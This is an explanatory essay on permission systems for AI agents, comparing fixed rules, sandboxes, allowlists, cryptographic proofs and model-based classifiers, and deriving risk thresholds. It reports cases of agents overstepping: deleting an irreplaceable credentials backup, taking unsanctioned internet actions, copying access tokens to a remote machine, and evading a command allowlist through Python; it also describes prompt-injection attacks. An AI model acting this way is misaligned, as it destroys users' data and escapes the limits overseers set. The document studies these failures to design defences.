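# Access control for AI agents whose outputs can only be checked probabilistically

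## Why is a yes-or-no permission hard to give to an AI agent?

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource, such as who may read a file, change a database record or switch off a server. It either allows or denies each request. For most of the field's history, requests came from a person or from a program following steps that a programmer had written in advance. An AI agent is instead a language model with access to tools such as a command line, a browser or a mail account, and it chooses each action itself, starting from an instruction in ordinary language. The permission system must then allow or deny actions that nobody listed beforehand, even when the user has described the goal in only a few words.

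An instruction to an AI agent can leave unclear which actions the user has authorised. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from the company that makes the Claude models, Anthropic, gives an example adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and programmers usually keep some branches on their own machines and others on a server shared with their team. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match their names, and issued a command to delete the matches. A conventional system would allow the command if the agent had a valid credential with permission to delete branches. But the user may have meant only the stale copies on her laptop. Anthropic designed its permission system to block the command because the user may not have authorised the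 deletion, the request was vague, and the deletion was irreversible.

### The parts of an access decision

*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the standard vocabulary. A subject is the person or program that makes a request. A resource, called an object in older literature, is the thing that needs protecting, and an action (or operation) is what the subject wants to do to it. The policy is the set of rules that determine which actions are allowed, for whom and under what conditions. In the branch case, the agent is the subject, the branches on the server are the resource and deletion is the action. Hu and colleagues add that every operation a computer performs must be on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority for it.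 A good decision therefore has to take account of both the agent, which makes the request, and the user, who holds the authority.

Access control needs a component, called a reference monitor, that intercepts every proposed action and allows or blocks it before it runs. Anderson (1972) described it in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and feared that a legitimate user would write a program to seize control of it. Anderson represented the policy as a matrix, with a row for each subject, a column for each object and the permitted operations in the cells. He also required that nobody can tamper with the monitor, that the system always invokes it, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

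The requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyze completely is hard for an AI judge to meet. Anderson faulted one commercial operating system of his day because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was too big for complete analysis. A language model with billions of learned parameters is much further from that standard. A model can still advise a reference monitor, but nobody can currently certify the model in Anderson's sense.

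Deciding and enforcing are separate jobs, which helps. In the scheme that Hu and colleagues describe, a policy decision point computes the answer and a policy enforcement point carries it out. For the branches, the enforcement point is the software that holds back the delete command until an answer arrives, while the decision point could be a ten-line rule, a language model or a person. Uncertainty about what the user meant affects only the decision, so engineers can make the enforcement point as dependable as any other small piece of software.

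*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives eight design principles for protection mechanisms, at least three of which bear directly on agents. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access. Fail-safe defaults means that the system denies access unless a rule gives a reason to allow it. Least privilege means that every program and every user works with the smallest set of permissions that the job requires. Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because somebody has to know what the job is to work out the smallest set, and an instruction like "clean up old branches" does not settle that. If it means only local branches, the agent needs no access to the server.

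Designers have organised policies in several ways. Role-based access control attaches permissions to job roles, so that anyone with the role "developer" may delete branches. Attribute-based access control evaluates properties of the subject, the resource and the circumstances: a developer may delete a branch if she created it and its contents are already part of the main project. Task-based access control grants the permissions that a particular task needs and withdraws them when the task ends, which looks like the natural fit for an agent. Its traditional form, however, relies on a fixed database that maps known tasks to permissions. Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*, point out that this breaks down when agents generate tasks that appear in no database. (Their own remedy, which weighs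 risk and uncertainty, belongs to the later question of how a probability becomes a permission.)

In all of these schemes, someone must first turn intentions into rules. Hu and colleagues warn that natural-language policies may be ambiguous and hard to encode in a form that a machine can enforce. An organisation can spend months on that translation. But an agent's user writes a small natural-language policy with every request, usually in a few seconds, and the system has to interpret it immediately.

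### Authorisation, facts and correctness

"Should this action run?" bundles together three questions, and a system can answer one of them well while getting another wrong:

- Is the action what the user authorised?
- Are the facts that the policy relies on true?
- Is the agent's output correct?

Authorisation here depends on a person's wishes. Saltzer and Schroeder define an unauthorised use of information as one "contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information". Such a use may also break the system's own constraints, but their definition doesn't require it. The branch deletion can therefore be unauthorised even though the rule permits it.

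Researchers now call this kind of action overeager, meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, distinguish it from sabotage and scheming, where a model pursues goals that diverge from the user's. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as neither malicious nor a policy violation in the traditional sense, which is roughly why conventional access control has trouble with it.

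*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an action as overeager if it falls outside what the prompt authorises, "explicitly or implicitly", and either changes something or reads from a location marked beforehand as sensitive. The definition is precise except for the word "implicitly", so the difficulty is in deciding what a prompt implicitly authorises.

In one of the benchmark's test cases, an agent completed its task but also deleted files without authorisation. The user asked it to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of the passwords and keys for a live system. A cautious agent would have deleted the rubbish and asked about the rest. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. The run still passed the benchmark's completion test because the rubbish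 was gone, so an evaluation that scored only task completion would have given it full marks.

Qu and colleagues also found that agents depend heavily on being told where the boundary is. They built pairs of prompts that were identical except for one block of text stating what the user consented to. Claude Code's rate of overeager runs was 0.0% with the block and 17.1% without it. They read this as evidence that the agent was matching the wording of the block rather than inferring the limits of the task. If they are right, we can infer rather little from good behaviour under carefully scoped instructions about how an agent will behave when told to "clean up old branches".

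The system can also be wrong about the facts a policy depends on, even when the request and the policy are both clear. Suppose the user had written "delete all my merged branches on the server", and the policy lets people delete branches they own. The system treats whoever created a branch as its owner, but a colleague took over one of the user's branches last month, so the system deletes the colleague's work. Anthropic lists such cases as honest mistakes, separately from overeager ones, because the agent has mistaken a shared resource for a test resource, or someone else's branch for its own.

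Similarly, the rule "Do not send confidential files outside the company" does not protect a confidential file whose sensitivity label is wrong. Even the older literature did not treat attributes as certain. Hu and colleagues note that labels may come from a resource's creator or from automated scanning tools, and that a system may attach a measure of confidence to an attribute and use it in the access decision.

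An agent's output can be incorrect even when every permission was rightly given. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a contract and save the summary in a project folder. The agent does only what she authorised, and the contract carries the right sensitivity label, but the summary misstates the notice period. If the next step is to send the summary to a client, the decision to permit that step may well depend on whether the summary is correct.

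Correctness is easier to check in some fields than in others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that programs can verify software outputs and that errors in software surface quickly. A qualified practitioner has to assess legal work. Long-range planning has no ground truth for checking whether a plan was the best one.

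The three questions need different evidence. The user can explain what she meant, the colleague or an accurate record can show who owns the branch, and a test or an expert can check whether the work is right. Passing the software tests is no evidence that the user wanted the branches deleted.

### What it means for a check to be wrong at some rate

For any of these questions, the system can run a test that is often right, such as comparing the proposed command with the conversation, scanning the file for personal data, or having a second model review the work. Such a test is called a probabilistic check. Because it is sometimes wrong, it provides evidence rather than proof. A permission classifier is a probabilistic check in which a model decides whether an agent's proposed action may run.

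It can be wrong in two directions. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 proposed actions, of which 40 ought to be blocked.

| | Check allows | Check blocks | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Action is legitimate | 912 | 48 | 960 |
| Action should be blocked | 6 | 34 | 40 |

In the table, the check allows 6 of the 40 actions it should block, a miss rate (or false-negative rate) of 15%. It blocks 48 of the 960 legitimate actions, a false-block rate (or false-positive rate) of 5%. The miss rate is a share of the actions that should be blocked, not of all the allowed actions. Of the 918 allowed actions, 6 are bad, or about 0.7%.

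A check that wrongly blocks only 5% of legitimate actions can still be wrong about most of the actions it blocks. The check blocked 82 actions and was right about 34 of them, or 41%. That share falls when bad actions are rarer. If only 4 actions in 1,000 deserved blocking and both error rates stayed the same, the check would stop between 3 and 4 bad actions on average and about 50 legitimate ones, so roughly 6% of its blocks would be right. A user who sees mostly mistaken blocks may stop taking them seriously, even though the check's error rates are unchanged.

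Designers can usually lower one error rate by accepting more of the other error, and how well deployed classifiers do has to be measured. The rows of the table make sense only if somebody knows which actions were legitimate. Who owns a branch is normally a fact that can be checked. Whether an action was authorised depends on what the user wanted, and outside observers disagree somewhat about that. When Qu and colleagues re-annotated a sample of 50 runs from their benchmark, agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is respectable, but it means that an error rate for authorisation partly reflects the labellers' judgement.

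### Why a valid identity and a valid token settle none of this

Much of the security around agents concerns identity, but establishing identity does not resolve the uncertain questions about a request. Authentication establishes who is making the request. Hu and colleagues write that it "is not the same as access control or authorization", and Anderson's reference monitor assumes that other measures have already authenticated the users. A token is a piece of data that a program presents to a service as proof of its permissions. In the branch case, a valid token shows that this agent may use this account and that the account may delete branches. It does not show whether the user meant the server, whether the branches are hers, or whether the pattern picked out the old ones.

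The gap persists even when a person has explicitly confirmed a request. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* follows a hypothetical employee, Emily, who signs in and asks her company's assistant for permission to view a customer dashboard. She confirms the access request that the assistant will file, then mentions that the dashboard's owner is away and asks whether the assistant could just give her access. The assistant tries to change the permission directly. Emily's sign-in and confirmation are genuine, but she confirmed only the filing of a request, which she has no power to approve. In the article's design, the application recognises the assistant as the caller and refuses. If the assistant had been using a shared administrator account, the change would have gone through, and the log would have shown a normal grant by an administrator. Security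 engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that ends up using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, makes the same point about longer chains, where a person's request passes through an application, an agent and a tool before it reaches the resource. He argues that a token represents authority for a certain scope but does not prove that the tool call at the end of the chain matches what the person delegated. He cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet without escaping the test environment. The agents could do more than anyone had intended to let them do. Milder versions occur in ordinary work. Lim and Neo relay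 a case that OpenAI reported about its model GPT-5.6 Sol. A user asked the agent to keep a job running, and when the job stalled, the agent copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart it.

Identity checks are still useful, because without them the system could not tell Emily's assistant from an administrator, and nobody could later trace who had asked for what. Narrower tokens also help by limiting the damage from a wrong guess. The design in Biometric Update, for example, ties Emily's confirmation to one request for one kind of access to one dashboard, and lets it expire if unused. But someone has to decide what a narrow token will cover before the system can issue it. For the branches, that means turning "clean up old branches" into a definite list. If the agent writes that list from its own reading of the request, the token will authorise whatever the agent guessed.

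## Which decisions can fixed rules still make?

To keep uncertainty out of the permission decision, some security practitioners would let only a deterministic rule, which always gives the same answer to the same input, grant permission. A model could still sort requests, flag odd ones or send them to a person. NHIMG, an industry site about the credentials and identities that software uses, argues that a classifier "should not be the final authority when the action has side effects". Deleting a branch and sending an email both have side effects, so on this view a model could never approve either.

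### The case for deterministic authorisation

A probabilistic check can give different answers to identical requests. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AJAR*, measured how often this happens in Claude Code's auto mode, where a permission classifier decides each action. When they sent the same inputs again, any two runs agreed on 95.4% to 95.9% of the verdicts, so more than 4% of the requests got a different answer for no reason a user could see.

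NHIMG also objects that the audit trail no longer proves that policy governed the action. Suppose a rule allows an agent to delete only merged branches. An auditor can recheck whether a deletion was allowed if the log records the rule and the state of the branch. But if the log records only a score of 0.93, the auditor can tell that a model produced the number, but not which policy justified the deletion.

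Finally, an agent cannot change the result of a fixed rule by persuasion. Agents read web pages, emails and files, any of which may contain a prompt injection (instructions planted to redirect the agent). These instructions may sway a model that reads them, but they have no effect on code that compares a branch name with a list.

I give consistency less weight than the arguments about audit and persuasion, because a consistent rule repeats its mistakes. A rule that treats whoever created a branch as its owner will let the agent delete the colleague's work every time.

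The strict position seems to belong mainly to practitioners. NHIMG interprets guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, as supporting this position, but concedes that there is no universal standard. The US government guide by Hu and colleagues does not require it, since the guide allows for uncertain attributes. Among research papers, *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) comes close because it defines a policy as a deterministic test that a request passes or fails, but this is an assumption of its model, not an argument against classifiers.

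### Written instructions and enforced gates

An agent can be persuaded to break a rule unless something other than the agent enforces it. Many teams instead put a rules file in the project folder, where the agent reads it along with everything else. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared such a file with an enforced gate. Three coding agents worked on small projects that tempted them to use a forbidden service route, call a destructive function, follow a planted instruction or install an unneeded package. For all but the package, a gate between the agent and a simulated service checked each request against a fixed list of forbidden ones, without using a model.

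Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. The gate blocked all 11 requests, including 7 from one agent that kept trying variations. In the 45 comparison runs with a neutral file and no gate, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 runs, although the service refused 3 of those.

The experiment shows that the gate worked, but not that the rules file failed, because an error in Dhuri's script kept the gate on in every run that compared the file with no file at these boundaries. Each condition also had only 15 runs per boundary, too few for a verdict under Dhuri's preregistered plan. The file may have helped. In all five runs without it, one agent used an access token it had found, while no such token reached the service in the runs with the file. This fits the finding by Qu and colleagues that agents overstep less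 when the prompt states the boundary.

Written instructions can change what an agent does, but the agent still has to interpret them. In Dhuri's ordinary programming tasks, OpenAI's Codex CLI applied one line of the instruction file to parts of the program that the task had not mentioned, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Three other agents had the same file, and their pass rates changed by less than 2.5 points. With an enforced rule, a programmer decides the interpretation once, and it applies to every agent.

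### What a fixed rule can enforce

One task in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking work, shows what each kind of rule can do. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by 100, so the agent should change the standing order from 1,100 to 1,200. The notice also contains a prompt injection to change a different standing order.

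A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, whatever the program is trying to do. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) presents sandboxes built for coding agents. In the strictest one, the operating system lets the agent write to only a few folders and denies it administrator rights, and a proxy limits its internet access to a fixed list of domains. Any program the agent starts inherits the same limits. The agent can still read files everywhere, so this sandbox protects against tampering but not snooping. In the rent task, a sandbox could cut the agent off from everything except the bank, but that would not separate the two changes, because both go to the bank.

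An allowlist permits the actions it names and blocks all others. Listing only tool names doesn't help here, because the right and wrong changes use the same tool. A list that also restricts the tool's inputs could allow changes only to the rent order. A narrow, short-lived token has a similar effect, but the bank enforces it and would accept changes only to that order for, say, ten minutes.

A hard denial rules out an action whatever else the policy permits. For example, a bank customer might forbid all payments to new recipients. In some products, the prohibition is fixed but a model judges whether an action falls under it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside the organisation, and a classifier decides whether a particular command falls under them.

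Information-flow control also takes account of where data came from. The system labels each piece of data and carries the label along whenever a program copies or combines the data. In CaMeL, a research system that uses this approach, a planning model works from the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program of tool calls. An interpreter runs the program and tracks the origin of every value. Before each sensitive call, it checks whether the call may use data from those origins. Text in the landlord's notice can supply an amount, but it cannot add a new payment to the program.

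The same labels can also block the legitimate task, because the new rent has to come from the notice that contains the injection. This is probably why CaMeL refused the correct change to 1,200 when Sharma and colleagues tested it on this case.

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these mechanisms in six coding-agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. They ran the same model on tasks whose materials contained attacks, first with each mechanism off and then with it on. The figures are shares of automatic checks. Each mechanism had its own tasks, so the rows do not rank the mechanisms.

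| Mechanism | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |

Network isolation stopped nearly every attack, but it also stopped work that needed the network. That work accounted for 161 of the 162 task checks lost. The command allowlist disrupted almost no work, but half of the attack checks still succeeded. In one run, the harness refused to start an unauthorised program, and the agent then ran it through Python, which was on the allowlist. Results also depend heavily on implementation. Limits on file paths cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI but made no difference in Claude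 Code.

### What a proof of authorisation proves

A bank that receives a narrow token may want evidence that somebody checked the policy before issuing the token. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose that each request carry this evidence in mathematical form. The agent's software computes hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the exact request and its circumstances. It publishes them in a statement *x*, along with the agent's public identifier, the policy version, a one-time number and a timestamp. It keeps the underlying data *w* private: a secret key, the full request, the circumstances, and attributes such as the user's role.

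The software then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing the private data behind it. The claim here is that *R*(*x*, *w*) = 1, which holds only if all of these conditions do:

- the secret key matches the agent's public identifier;
- the full request matches its published hash;
- the circumstances match their published hash;
- *P*(attributes, request, circumstances) = 1, where *P* is the policy.

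If someone changes the rent from 1,200 to 12,000, the hash changes and the old proof no longer matches. The one-time number lets the bank reject a copy of a proof it has already accepted. The prototype implements only part of this design and does not yet tie the proof to the circumstances.

None of these conditions tests whether the attributes and circumstances are true. A proof that the user may delete her own branch is still valid if the ownership record is out of date. Similarly, the input might include "the user approved this deletion" because a model interpreted her message that way. The proof then shows that the policy permits the deletion *if* she approved it, but doesn't make it any more certain that she did. A trusted registry could sign the ownership record, but the signature would only show who vouched for the record, not that it was still correct.

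*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) uses the word "proof" more loosely, for a structured record of why an action should go ahead. If an agent wants to shut down a cloud server, the record lists the action, the server's current traffic and ownership, the relevant policies, the risk, and the maximum authority the system may grant. Several independent evaluators inspect the record. If enough approve, the system creates a temporary identity that can shut down that server within a set time window, perhaps after checking the traffic again.

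He and Yu acknowledge that "a proof alone is a claim". They want different kinds of evaluator because one that applies the written rule correctly may still be using stale data. Their evaluators include simulations and people, so approval again depends on judgements that can be wrong. But the scheme limits the damage a wrong approval can do, and it lets an auditor reconstruct what the evaluators believed at the time. This largely answers the complaint about audit trails while still allowing fallible evidence.

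### How much unneeded privilege remains

A policy can also permit far more than the task requires. Benchmarks usually count successful attacks and completed tasks, so a defence that would have allowed a harmful payment looks perfect if the agent never proposed one. Sharma and colleagues therefore presented defences with calls that no agent had made. From AgentDojo's 97 tasks they built 10,471 tests, in which some calls were necessary and others had the wrong tool, recipient or amount. They gave each unneeded call a weight for harm, from 1 for a reversible, private action such as reading a calendar to 27 for an irreversible one that affects money or other people. Their measure is:

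leakage = weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls

With one balance check (weight 1) and one payment to a stranger (weight 27), a defence that allowed only the balance check would leak 1/28, or 3.6%, while one that allowed only the payment would leak 27/28, or 96.4%.

The table gives results with Anthropic's Sonnet 5 as the model behind each defence. In AC4A and Progent, the model writes a policy for the task and ordinary code enforces it. In Permission Assistant and auto mode, the model judges each call. The two allowlists are reference points that Sharma and colleagues built from the benchmark's solutions.

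| Defence | Leakage | Required calls allowed | Tasks completed, without → with defence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Allowlist of tool names | 35.5% | 100% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | – | 92.4% → 89.0% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% → 50.5% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6% → 64.9% |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| Allowlist of exact calls | 0.2% | 91% | – |

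The allowlist of exact calls shows that fixed rules can be very strict when their author already knows the solution. In real use, nobody knows it in advance. The correct rent is unknown until the agent reads the notice, so a rule's author can't limit the rent to 1,200 when the task begins. Progent partly solves this problem by rewriting its policy as results arrive. When Sharma and colleagues froze Progent's first policy, leakage rose from 10.3% to 16.1%.

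The results give little support to the idea that enforcing a policy with ordinary code is tighter than letting a model judge each call. Permission Assistant, which judges each call, had the lowest leakage of the five defences, although its margin of error overlaps with those of CaMeL, Progent and AC4A. Auto mode had the highest by a clear distance. Part of the reason is its purpose: Anthropic aims it at actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment, and not at everything a task could do without. (How often such classifiers make mistakes on their own terms is a separate matter.)

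Enforcing a policy with ordinary code does not guarantee consistent decisions if a model writes the policy. Repeated runs of AC4A on identical inputs agreed on 91.2% to 93.0% of verdicts, a lower rate than auto mode's. An organisation that wants identical requests to receive identical decisions has to settle the policy itself in advance.

These figures depend on what counts as unneeded. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels, and the rest come from rules that Sharma and colleagues wrote. Those rules count a call as unneeded if it reaches the goal with a tool that the benchmark's solution doesn't use.

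### What strict rules cost

Davidovich and colleagues measured how policy enforcement affected 12 coding agents on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three runs of each. Under the strictest policy, every agent's task completion rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%.

Seven of the tasks were impossible because they required something the policy forbade. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of that loss came from 32 tasks where the policy blocked the benchmark's published solution but left another way to complete the task. Success on those fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the remaining 50, the published solution still worked and success barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%). An organisation can therefore predict much of the loss before any agent runs by checking whether its usual procedures still work under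 a policy.

When agents hit a restriction, they rarely gave up and more often ran out of time or delivered something wrong. In two tasks run 100 times under each condition, the typical cost roughly tripled, almost always because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling its tools from scratch.

The agents learned of each restriction only when a command failed, so better error messages might reduce these problems. Davidovich and colleagues work for Accomplish AI, which funded the study. They did not test how much security the policy provides.

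### The reply: people write rules that are too broad

The main objection to fixed rules is that they either block legitimate work or permit too much. People tend to loosen strict rules that block their work, and Anthropic's data suggest how far they go. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allow every shell command and "another 43%" have rules that cover a whole interpreter, such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it is given, so an agent allowed to use Python can in practice do almost anything.

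Anthropic doesn't make clear what the 43% is a share of. If it means all active users, then nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that amounts to no restriction. If it means the users who wrote rules, then about half of them did, or roughly a quarter of all active users. Either way, many users have a deterministic policy that is consistent but protects them from very little. In auto mode, Anthropic sets these broad rules aside so that commands cannot skip the classifier. Anthropic published the figures while arguing for that classifier, but the pattern matches what Zhu and colleagues saw when an agent used Python to get around an allowlist.

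For some actions, better fixed rules seem to me to be the right answer, provided a security team writes them and not a programmer in a hurry. An organisation can list its production databases and forbid agents to delete them, and no classifier should be able to override that. But Dhuri notes that the gate in his experiment worked because he could write down each boundary in advance. Nobody can list the right edits in advance for work inside a project folder, where an agent may edit hundreds of files in an afternoon.

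NHIMG advises organisations with regulated data to require explicit policy approval for every write action, external message and change of privileges. For a coding agent, this means either granting a general permission to write in the project folder or asking a person to approve each write. The general permission would have let Claude Code delete the backup in the test by Qu and colleagues. A person can also misinterpret a vague instruction, so asking for approval each time still relies on fallible judgement.

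### What rules leave undecided

Suppose a careful programmer writes rules for an agent asked to "clean up old branches". The agent gets a token that works for one project and expires in an hour. It may never touch the main branch, and it may delete only branches that this user created, that the team has merged, and that nobody has changed for 90 days. Eleven branches on the server qualify.

These rules prevent most of the ways the task could go badly wrong, but they can't be used to tell whether the user was thinking of the server at all, or whether a colleague has since taken over one of the eleven branches. A rule forbidding all deletions on the server would avoid the problem, but then the agent couldn't tidy the server for anyone who did want that. Whether the agent should delete the eleven branches or ask first depends on how likely the user is to have meant them, how much harm a mistake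 would do, and whether anyone could restore them.

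## How does a probability become a permission?

Even when a permission system can't determine whether the user meant the eleven branches on the server, it can estimate the probability that she did. It then needs a rule for turning that estimate into a decision. Security engineers have faced this problem with biometric logins and with access to classified documents, and in both cases they decided how much error to accept and built a rule around it.

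### Biometric logins

A fingerprint reader rarely gets exactly the same measurement twice, so it scores how closely the new print resembles the stored one and accepts the user if the score passes a threshold. A false match admits an impostor, and a false non-match rejects the right person.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), requires a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. The false-match limit used to be 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. A biometric reader at both limits would reject its owner at 500 times the rate at which it accepts a stranger. NIST considers this reasonable because a rejected user can often try again or log in another way.

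NIST doesn't let users log in with a biometric match alone. It notes that the comparison is probabilistic, unlike the other ways of logging in, and also requires the user to have a physical device. After five failed attempts in a row, or ten if the system can detect fake biometrics, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt.

Much of NIST's approach to biometrics depends on conditions that don't hold for an AI agent. Testers can measure a false-match rate because they know whose finger was on the reader, but they have no such record of what a user meant by "clean up old branches". A second attempt often fixes a false non-match because the finger lands differently, whereas rerunning the same classifier on the same deletion gives no new information about what the user wanted. NIST also sets the 1-in-10,000 rate for impostors who make no effort to imitate anyone, and warns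 that it doesn't account for active impersonation. An agent that has read a prompt injection may be closer to the active case. NIST also requires one fixed threshold, which suits a system that only checks identity better than an agent whose actions may range from reading a file to deleting a database.

### Risk bands for classified documents

The harm from a mistake varies from one request to the next with classified documents, as it does with agents. JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the classification system for the Pentagon in *Horizontal Integration* (2004). According to the Washington Times (2004), JASON found the rules so unwieldy that frustrated military personnel often bypassed them. JASON wanted the system to judge the risk of each transaction. Showing someone a document once on a secure screen, for example, is less risky than handing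 the same person a paper copy. JASON proposed raising risk to its "tolerable maximum (but no higher)", rather than minimising it, so that as much information as possible could flow (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2004).

Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, built a prototype of such a system at IBM. They defined risk as an expected loss:

risk = probability of damage × value of damage

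They then divided the scale of risk into bands. The system allows access below a "soft boundary" and denies it above a "hard boundary". Between the two, it allows access with precautions, such as closer auditing or a sandbox. When a user reads a document in the middle band, the system deducts the risk from that user's personal risk budget, and the organisation later compares what each user achieved with the risk they used. Administrators can move the boundaries when conditions change.

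The older rule that Cheng and colleagues started from treats the risk of a deliberate leak as all or nothing: zero if the reader's clearance is at least as high as the document's sensitivity, and certain otherwise. They replaced this step with a smooth curve. A "temptation index" *T* rises with the document's sensitivity level *o* and falls with the reader's clearance level *s*:

*T* = *a*^(*o* − *s*) / (*m* − *o*)

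Here *a* is the factor by which a document's value grows with each level, and *m* is a sensitivity so high that no machine should make the decision. A second formula converts *T* to a probability between 0 and 1. With the paper's example settings, a reader with clearance 5 has a 5.6% chance of leaking a level-5 document, a 27% chance for level 6 and a nearly 100% chance for level 7.

Nobody measured these probabilities. The same settings imply a 4.7% chance that the most trusted reader leaks the least sensitive document, which seems high. Cheng and colleagues accept that they are guessing, but argue that every access-control policy is a guess and that theirs at least makes the guess explicit. A 2010 follow-up, *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity*, also treats the sensitivity labels and clearances as uncertain.

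The design assumes a human reader. A clearance summarises what investigators found about a person, and a risk budget works because the organisation rewards people for using it well. An agent has no career to protect, and it may follow one instruction correctly and misread the next. Cheng and colleagues allowed only human users of the prototype to get exceptional access, and a strict rule stopped programs from ever reading above their level.

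Their formula also covers only the disclosure of information and does not include a value for the benefit of access. The user judges that benefit when deciding whether to spend the budget. For an agent, somebody has to assign the value in advance.

### Deriving the threshold

The decision is easiest to work out by writing down what each mistake costs. Let

- *p* be the probability that the action is unauthorised;
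- *L* be the loss if an unauthorised action runs;
- *B* be the value lost by blocking a legitimate action;
- *c* be the cost of a further check.

The three costs share a unit, such as money or minutes of the user's time. Allowing a legitimate action and blocking an unauthorised one both cost nothing.

Suppose first that the system can only allow or block. Allowing has an expected cost of *pL*, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Allowing is cheaper when *pL* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

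*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

Now suppose the system can also run a further check that always finds the right answer. Checking costs *c* whatever *p* is. Allowing is cheaper than checking when *pL* < *c*, and blocking is cheaper than checking when (1 − *p*)*B* < *c*. The system should therefore

- allow the action if *p* < *c*/*L*;
- block it if *p* > 1 − *c*/*B*;
- check further if *p* lies in between.

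The table applies these rules to an edit that the user can reverse and a deletion that she can't, with *B* = 10 and *c* = 1 in both cases.

| | Reversible edit (*L* = 20) | Irreversible deletion (*L* = 1,000) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No further check available: allow below | 33.3% | 0.99% |
| Flawless check available: allow below | 5% | 0.1% |
| Flawless check available: block above | 90% | 90% |

At a score of 1%, allowing the edit has an expected loss of 0.2. A check has a loss of 1, so the edit should run without one. Allowing the deletion has an expected loss of 10 and blocking it has an expected loss of 9.9, so a check is much the best option. A designer who used one threshold for both actions would get one of them wrong.

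The blocking point is the same for both actions because a blocked action can't cause the loss *L*. Once *c* exceeds *BL*/(*B* + *L*), which is 6.7 for the edit and 9.9 for the deletion, a check isn't worthwhile at any probability, and the system should simply allow or block the action.

A classifier that answers only yes or no may be of little use for the deletion. In the hypothetical check that let through 6 of 40 bad actions, about 0.7% of the allowed actions and 41% of the blocked ones were bad. If those rates held for edits, the system could run an allowed edit and review a blocked one. If they held for deletions, both rates would fall between 0.1% and 90%, the range in which the system should check further. It would then do the same thing whatever the classifier answered, so it could skip the classifier.

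No real check is flawless, and this matters most when *L* is large. Suppose the check misses a share *m* of unauthorised actions but never blocks a legitimate one. Its expected cost becomes *c* + *pmL*, and blocking is the cheapest option once *p* exceeds (*B* − *c*)/(*B* + *mL*). If the check misses one bad action in ten, the blocking point for the edit falls from 90% to 75%. For the deletion it falls from 90% to 8.2%. If the best available check is that unreliable, the system should refuse many irreversible actions outright, even when they are probably legitimate. (How often human reviewers miss things is a separate matter.)

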